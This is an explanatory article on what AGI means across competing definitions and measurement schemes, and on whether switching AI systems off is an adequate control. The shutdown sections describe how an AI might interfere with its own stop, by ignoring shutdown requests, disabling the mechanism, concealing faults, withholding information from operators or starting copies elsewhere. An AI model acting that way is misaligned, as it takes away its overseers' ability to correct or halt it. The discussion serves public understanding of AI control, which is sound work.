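# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether switching it off is an adequate control

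## What is AGI, and why does the off switch matter to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning an unfamiliar job. The term also refers to the research goal of building such a system. Definitions differ on the exact standard; *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Several leading developers have made AGI their goal, and in September 2026 OpenAI's president said he thought it had arrived. Arguments about what could go wrong with such a system tend to raise, eventually, the option of switching it off.

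### Narrow and general systems

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* lists translation, protein structure prediction and game playing as examples. A system trained for one of these may be excellent at it but have no skill that transfers to the others.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes performance (depth), which is how well a system does a task, from generality (breadth), which is how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, so its performance is superhuman, but it only does arithmetic. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is AI, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*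 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites it as a case of extreme skill in a narrow domain. ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, would attempt almost any written task, but Morris and colleagues rated its performance on most of them as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's.

Generality also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general. According to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to that split and proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. Definitions of AGI usually don't require physical work. Morris and colleagues hold that a robot body adds to a system's generality, but that a system can qualify as AGI without one.

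Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. It means an AI system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive domain, not just in a few, as a calculator does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans, rather than just individuals. It treats human-level AGI and superintelligence as two ranges on one continuum, so a system could reach the first and stay well short of the second.

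### Where the name came from

Researchers were already aiming at human-level machine intelligence at the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field of AI, but the phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper warning of a new arms race. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant machines that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

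Later retellings often omit the military setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military". The setting matters to the history, though, because much of Gubrud's worry was about the obedience of a war machine that runs itself and follows orders without delay or resistance.

Few people noticed the phrase, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, later came up with it independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is real as well. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". For a while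 the book's planned title used both names. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, listed that chapter as forthcoming in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The editors passed over the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because it already had a technical meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. They also passed over "human-level intelligence" because people's abilities vary so much from task to task that the level is hard to define for a machine designed differently.

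In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) offered what they called a loose definition. An AGI has a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve complex problems of many kinds in many settings, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. This definition includes autonomy, which many later ones leave out, and does not rely on a comparison with people, as many later ones do.

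A research community formed around the name. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said it began with a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, followed by a full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008 and one every year after that. At the workshop he realised how many AI researchers had kept their AGI projects quiet because they feared that open interest would damage their reputations.

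### What there is to switch off

In everyday speech "the AI" is one thing. An engineer who has to stop it is dealing with several.

A model is a very large mathematical function that a developer has fitted to data in a process called training. It takes in text, images or other data and computes an output. The numbers that training produces are the model's weights, which are stored in ordinary computer files. The model runs only when a computer loads the weights into memory and starts calculating, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can do that. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them, and models with published weights are called open-weight models. One file can supply any number of running copies, and stopping one copy doesn't affect the others or the file. Gubrud noted in 1997 that a human expert takes twenty years to educate, whereas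 a machine expert, once it exists, can be duplicated for as long as there is hardware to run it.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools in pursuit of a goal. In a typical design, a surrounding program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a next step, perhaps a web search or a computer command. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it. An agent may work like this for minutes or days, with nobody reading each step.

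A deployment is a model in use, together with its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, the machines it runs on, and the people or programs it serves. Burnell and colleagues point out that modern systems may also call on other AI systems and the parts are often hard to separate. They recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone.

Shutdown means stopping a running AI system. It ranges from ending one agent's task to withdrawing a deployment from its customers to halting every copy of a model. Deleting the weights is a further step that makes a restart impossible if no other copy exists. Morris and colleagues would count a system as AGI for what it can do, even if its developer never released it, but an off switch is useful only once the system is running.

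### Two kinds of stop

There are two ways to turn off a laptop. Choosing "shut down" from a menu signals each open program to close, and a program with unsaved work can delay the shutdown. Holding down the power button turns the machine off whatever the programs are doing.

AI systems have the same two kinds of stop. A cooperative stop relies on the system obeying a request, such as a message telling an agent to finish and exit. An enforced stop works whatever the system does. Peter Hall collected examples in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in Scientific American in September 2026. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, mentions cutting the servers' power or network connection. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the stop into the chips in data centres, so that each chip would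 cease to operate unless it received a fresh message from the authorities every minute. "Kill switch" is the policy term for an emergency mechanism that throttles, suspends or shuts down an AI system, and it can refer to either kind of stop.

The two kinds of stop differ in what they rely on, which may not be obvious from their appearance. A red button on a wall is a cooperative stop if it works by sending the agent a request to shut down. So is a shutdown script that the agent has permission to edit.

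In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two parts of cooperation. The agent shuts down when asked, and it does not try to prevent the request. An agent could do the first without the second by obeying every shutdown order while withholding information that would have led its operators to order a shutdown.

### "People can always turn it off"

A common reply to worries about advanced AI is that a computer is a machine, and people can turn it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. If a model runs on known machines, its operator can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or power down the hardware.

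If people can easily shut down a malfunctioning AI system, even a very capable one can do damage only until someone switches it off, and there is less reason for alarm. Thorstad calls this a natural objection to the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. He also identifies the opposite claim, that people could not easily shut down malfunctioning agents, as a key premise in the leading arguments for that risk.

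Switching a system off depends on several things going right. Sienicki and Sienicki find three assumptions in "turn it off": that people identify the dangerous activity in time, that they can trace it to components within their reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. Adding authority, which they discuss separately, and the system's own conduct gives a working breakdown of five conditions.

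1. Somebody notices the fault in time. "In time" means before the harm is done, or at least before it has spread too far to contain. Stopping a system late can still prevent further damage, but it does not recall a payment, or undo a decision that other people and programs have already acted on.

2. Somebody has both the authority and the will to act. These can come apart: a technician may have the password and no permission to use it, while a director with permission hesitates. Nitzberg observes that people would have to decide when pulling the lever is warranted, possibly before they have all the information.

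3. The stop reaches every running copy. Copies may run in several data centres, belong to different companies or sit in different countries. Other automated processes may also be carrying on with work that the system started. Vermeer's example of an easy case is local, a cable that somebody unplugs.

4. The system does not interfere. A lathe has no picture of its own emergency stop. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law on interrupting AI agents, what distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems is the capacity to model the stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Interference could be as mild as ignoring a request. It could also mean disabling the mechanism, concealing the fault or starting another copy elsewhere, and in those last two cases it would undermine the conditions about noticing and reach too. None of it presupposes hatred or consciousness in the machine.

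5. The cost of stopping is bearable. If a hospital or a payments network has come to depend on the system, the people in charge may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop it and still have no workable way of doing without it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether an independent fallback exists, as well as how much depends on the system.

A cooperative stop depends on the fourth condition by definition. An enforced stop depends on it less, though somebody still has to decide to use it and know where the copies are. The conditions can also conflict. Spare copies of a system keep a service running when one fails, which makes stopping that one less disruptive, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that additional copies of a hazardous process also make it harder to interrupt.

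A pocket calculator meets all five conditions without anybody planning for it. Its owner can put it in a drawer, it cannot resist, and a replacement is cheap. Generality affects each condition. A system that can do most of what people do can also learn how data centres and shutdown procedures work. Employers also have reasons to give it many jobs at once, on many machines, including jobs that people used to know how to do.

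## Where do the main definitions set the bar for AGI?

Saying that an AI system matches people across the range of cognitive tasks does not specify which people, which tasks, or under what conditions. The main definitions of AGI differ on these points. Some are based on what a system can do, others on how efficiently it learns, and one is a formula that makes no reference to people. A system can therefore meet one definition and fall far short of another.

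### Work that people get paid for

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person to guide each step would not count, however good its work, and neither would one that only matches human performance. "Most" presumably means more than half, though the Charter does not specify whether to count by occupation, by hours or by pay. Much paid work is physical, but Morris and colleagues take the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical work.

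The idea of defining AGI by paid work is older than OpenAI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find it in a 2005 paper by Nils Nilsson, who held that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. The case for this definition, as Aguilera Briones (2026) puts it in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that AGI matters to society largely because of how it would affect work, so it makes sense to measure that effect.

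Economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace a worker because it is cheaper, even if it doesn't think as well, and it can match people at tasks nobody pays for. Morris and colleagues add that law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job, in which case it would fail a test based on value actually earned for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, even if employers don't adopt it. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could answer that question without deploying the systems.

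OpenAI also showed its staff a five-tier scale of progress towards AGI in July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The scale runs from chatbots through human-level problem solving, agents, and systems that help with invention, to AI that can do the work of an entire organization. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman (2026), restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

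### What a human mind can do

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Shane Legg defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a definition he and Goertzel popularized along with the name. Read literally, Hassabis's definition sets a higher bar, because it includes the best work of everyone who ever lived, such as composing the *Eroica* or proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Legg's definition requires only what ordinary people can do. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set the bar higher still in 2023. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition, under which AGI arrives when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

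The human mind is used as the standard because it is the only clear example of general intelligence. Hassabis also argues that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A definition based on the human mind does not depend on markets, and researchers can apply it to unreleased systems.

Testing a system against a definition of AGI raises further questions. Morris and colleagues ask "what tasks?" and "which people?", and Aguilera Briones adds the conditions of access and effort. A person making a claim about a system usually chooses the tasks too, and can choose ones that suit it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five specific tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into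 symbols. Morris and colleagues welcome the attempt but point out that, although failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, passing all five would not show that it is. *A Definition of AGI* comes closest to a fixed test, because it compares systems with a well-educated adult and scores each cognitive domain.

### Depth and breadth graded separately

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, replaced the single bar with a grid that classifies systems by six levels of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The grid's percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is measured against that of fluent, literate English users.

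| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | crowdwork by people online |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
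| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on *most* cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it did worse at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right.

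Morris and colleagues base the grid on six principles. They require both breadth and depth, and they disregard deployment. They grade what a system can do rather than how it does it, so consciousness and human-like thinking don't matter. They treat what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, as essential. They want test tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score. They also prefer a series of stages to a single endpoint, partly because each stage brings its own risks.

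Morris and colleagues use the grid to compare other definitions, placing Legg's at Competent and the OpenAI Charter's two levels higher, at Virtuoso. The Charter's placement is debatable because "outperform humans" could mean outperforming the median worker, which would be Competent, or nearly all workers, which would be Virtuoso.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a list of tasks for the grid. They also declined to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100 percent. They write that finding tasks people can typically do but the system cannot is enough to show that it is not AGI at a given level. That is hard to reconcile with a rating based on most tasks, because a system could do nine tasks in ten superbly and fail the tenth completely. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a taxonomy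 of the abilities to test.

### How efficiently a system learns

The definitions so far are all based on skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because with enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a system can reach almost any level at one task and still be helpless at the next. Playing chess well suggests intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would serve for other things as well. A chess program need not have learned that way, so its play is not evidence of those abilities.

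Chollet therefore defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks depart from that practice. He put this into mathematics. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen scope. *Value* is how much the tester cares about the task. *Skill* is the level the system reaches after training. *Priors* are the share of a good solution that was already present in the system before training, and *experience* is the relevant new information it took in along the way.

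*Generalization difficulty* measures how much of a good solution is missing from the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, even when the system can also use its initial knowledge. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule gives the wrong answer for the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

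In a made-up example, two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so a test of skill alone would rank them equal. Dividing the difficulty by priors plus experience gives them different scores. The first system needed experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The second needed experience of 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5.

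The formula yields a score but no pass mark, so it doesn't define when a system becomes AGI. The tester also chooses the scope and the values, and Chollet acknowledges that by human-like intelligence he means efficiency at tasks that matter to humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. In practice, researchers rely on Chollet's puzzle test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which critics suspect measures a knack for one kind of puzzle. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. That seems right, but passing is weaker evidence of intelligence because it could come from heavy practice on similar puzzles, which Chollet set out to discount.

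### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and programs alike. From dozens of existing definitions they distilled one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

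- π (pi) is the agent, which here means anything that chooses actions. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
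- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

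The weights heavily favour simple environments. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns a tenth of the possible reward in the simpler environment adds about a hundred times as much to its score as an agent that earns all of it in the more complex one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue earns little in any other. A crude program that just records which actions have earned rewards before would score higher than Deep Blue.

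Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can compute even a single K(μ). Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish with the right output or run for ever. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

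The formula itself has also drawn objections. K depends on the programming language (strictly, the reference machine), and Legg and Hutter admit that a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. Goldfeder and colleagues call the standard unachievable because no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method works best on every problem. But that theorem gives all problems equal weight, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, which can also rank imperfect agents without requiring any of them to be strong everywhere. The formula sets no threshold for AGI, and Legg and Hutter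 were unsure how well a human would score. Today it is used mostly as a conceptual tool. Genewein and colleagues, for example, formally define progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical score.

### Objections to the name

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to drop the term "AGI". They argue that humans are specialists at what their ancestors needed to survive, and seem general to themselves because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in history by human standards, yet an ordinary chess program beats him easily. A definition that uses humans as its model of generality is therefore inconsistent, they argue. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do things that people cannot do at all.

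Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and so handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They have the stronger argument on that narrow point, but it is more an objection to the word "general" than to the bar itself. "As good as people at what people do" remains a meaningful standard even if people are specialists, and the proposed replacement has a familiar problem, which is how to decide which tasks are "important".

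In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and called AGI a very good marketing slogan. She argued that strength in one cognitive ability can limit another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners.

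Others simply find the term unhelpful. In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because different companies and individuals mean different things by it (Newsio, 2025). Earlier that year, he had been eager to say that AGI looked imminent, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that "AGI" pointed in a rough but helpful direction when every real system was far from meeting any definition. Now that the best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, she argues, two people using the word may have quite different things in mind.

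Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on a task by itself for days or weeks. This is a higher bar than Legg's.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company runs an office system named Ledger. Ledger beats 92 percent of skilled adults on 85 percent of a broad set of cognitive tasks, including most of what office workers do, and does so at a lower cost. It does worse than an unskilled person on the rest. It retains nothing from one week to the next, and it needs thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar puzzle that most people learn from three. It has no body. The company has set it to wait for a person's approval before every step.

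| Definition | Does Ledger meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | No, as its owners have set it up | It is not highly autonomous |
| Hassabis and Legg | No | Remembering and learning are things people typically do |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI by the percentiles | It may still fail for want of metacognitive skill |
| Chollet | Low score, no pass mark | It needs too much experience |
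| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No | It does not adapt quickly |
| Amodei | No | It cannot work alone for days |

If the owners switch off the approval step, Ledger's abilities do not change, but it then has a fair claim to meet the Charter's definition, provided that physical work does not count and that its work holds up without the checks. A better memory would not strengthen that claim, but it would remove one of the two obstacles under Hassabis's and Legg's definitions.

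Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that generative AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only if outperforming the adult on a chosen set of tasks was enough. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its comparison but requires AI to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, which the systems of the time did not. One person did the scoring and the evidence has aged, but people who agree on the comparison group and every test result can still disagree about whether AGI exists if they require different ranges of abilities. Aguilera Briones notes that the choice of definition can move company valuations, trigger or defer regulation and settle contractual rights.

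### Autonomy, goals and physical action

Ledger's approval step is also a control, because a person can stop the work by withholding the next approval, without any special mechanism. Of the five kinds of definition, only the Charter's requires AGI to be autonomous. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, on which AI acts as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent working without supervision. More capable systems make the higher grades workable, but designers and users choose the grade, and they may choose a low one for a very capable system. The grade of autonomy matters at least as much for control as the capability level, because a fault is harder to notice in time when a system works unattended. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at the top grade acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should, but a system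 that lacked those qualities could also run unattended.

Goals are separate from autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes the capacity to operate without outside guidance from the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A backup program that runs every night has some autonomy but none of the second ability. Hassabis's and Legg's descriptions of AGI don't specify what the system is trying to achieve, and Chollet states that he does not model why a system would pursue high skill. Legg and Hutter's formula does include goals, in the form of rewards, and rates an agent by the total it collects. Goals matter to whether a system would interfere with its own shutdown. A program that only answers questions has no goal that depends on what happens after it answers, but an agent that chooses actions for their effect on future reward may choose differently if an action could stop the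 rewards.

Ideas of AGI used to include physical action. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later proposed a test in which a machine enters a stranger's house and makes coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical ability when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Of the three omissions, physical ability matters least to control. A system without a body could still copy a file, change a permission or persuade an operator to wait, and it may be able to lock the door against a technician who has come to unplug it.

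## How is human-level ability across domains measured?

Testing whether an AI system matches people requires a list of abilities, a group of people to compare it with, and a way to interpret the results together. Two teams have proposed detailed schemes that differ on all three points. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, gives each system a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ten separate comparisons with people, without an overall score.

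### A theory of how people differ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a shared factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a typical set of tests.

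Later psychologists looked for finer structure with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across many people. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory draws on about a century of such studies to arrange abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling the gist of a story, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives in person now follow this theory, at least loosely.

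Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human cognition. They derived ten domains from its broad abilities and weighted each at 10 percent, so that a system could not get a high score by doing well in only a few. They divided each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two, planning one, and adapting to unstated rules one.

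The scheme describes tasks and gives sample questions, and an evaluator judges whether the system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed exam, a developer can't reach 100 percent just by training a model on a published set of questions, and an evaluator who suspects such training can reword the questions. However, two evaluators may reach different totals for the same system, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

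### Ten domains, ten points each

The published scores cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around given flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
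| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
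| **Total (percent)** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some domains and below it in others. The table shows how far the model falls below human level in a domain but not how far it rises above it, because no domain can earn more than ten points. A model that does mathematics better than any adult gets the same ten points as one that only matches a well-educated adult.

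The largest gap is in long-term memory storage, where neither model earned a point. The tests check whether a system still remembers, a day or a week later, something it learned in use, such as a face and a name, the ending of a user's draft novel or a new format for a balance sheet. Retrieval is a separate domain because it concerns knowledge the model already has from training. Each model earned four of the six points for producing words and ideas fluently, but none of the four points for accuracy, because it made up facts too often.

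Users may not notice such gaps, because developers work around them. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work every time it runs, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks, and that searching a database cannot replace learning from experience.

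GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now old, and their totals don't describe the best systems of late 2026. The 57 percent is best read as a worked example of the method. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only those two models in August 2026. In September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's domain scores to represent a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available.

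### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but only some of them match the CHC domains. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning, holding back an impulsive response, and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight. Burnell and colleagues place general knowledge under memory. They don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it alongside the ten.

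The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They criticise earlier schemes for lacking robust comparisons with people. The AGI score seems open to that criticism, since it uses a well-educated adult as its standard without testing a sample of such adults.

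In the third stage, evaluators calculate the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms in each faculty. If it beats 920 of 1,000 people at reasoning, it is at the 92nd percentile for reasoning. The ten percentiles form its cognitive profile. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some ordinary tasks, even if it does well in the other faculties. Burnell and colleagues also want error margins on every result, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts. Google DeepMind returned to that problem in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models get simple everyday questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

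The paper illustrates the method with profiles of three hypothetical systems. Researchers need tests before they can profile real systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests that existed. The company therefore ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced prizes worth $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

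One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer. GAUGE gives a model questions about mathematics, logic and facts over several turns. It measures how accurately the model judges its own confidence, whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. A model that correctly reports low confidence and then answers anyway does badly. The winners tested eight models from four families, but the release gives no scores or comparison with people.

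In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon, another winner, describes entering two tests with a partner and winning a track prize for the one on executive functions. The contest has therefore supplied some of the tests needed for the first stage. Comparing models with the representative sample of adults is a separate and probably more expensive task.

### Adding up a jagged profile

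Suppose a system scores 100 percent in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its plain average is (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10, or 90 percent, which looks close to AGI. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

High scores can offset low ones in the plain average. They do so much less in the geometric mean, and less still in the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. The table below shows how each mean changes as the memory score rises and the other nine stay at 100 percent.

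| Memory score | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
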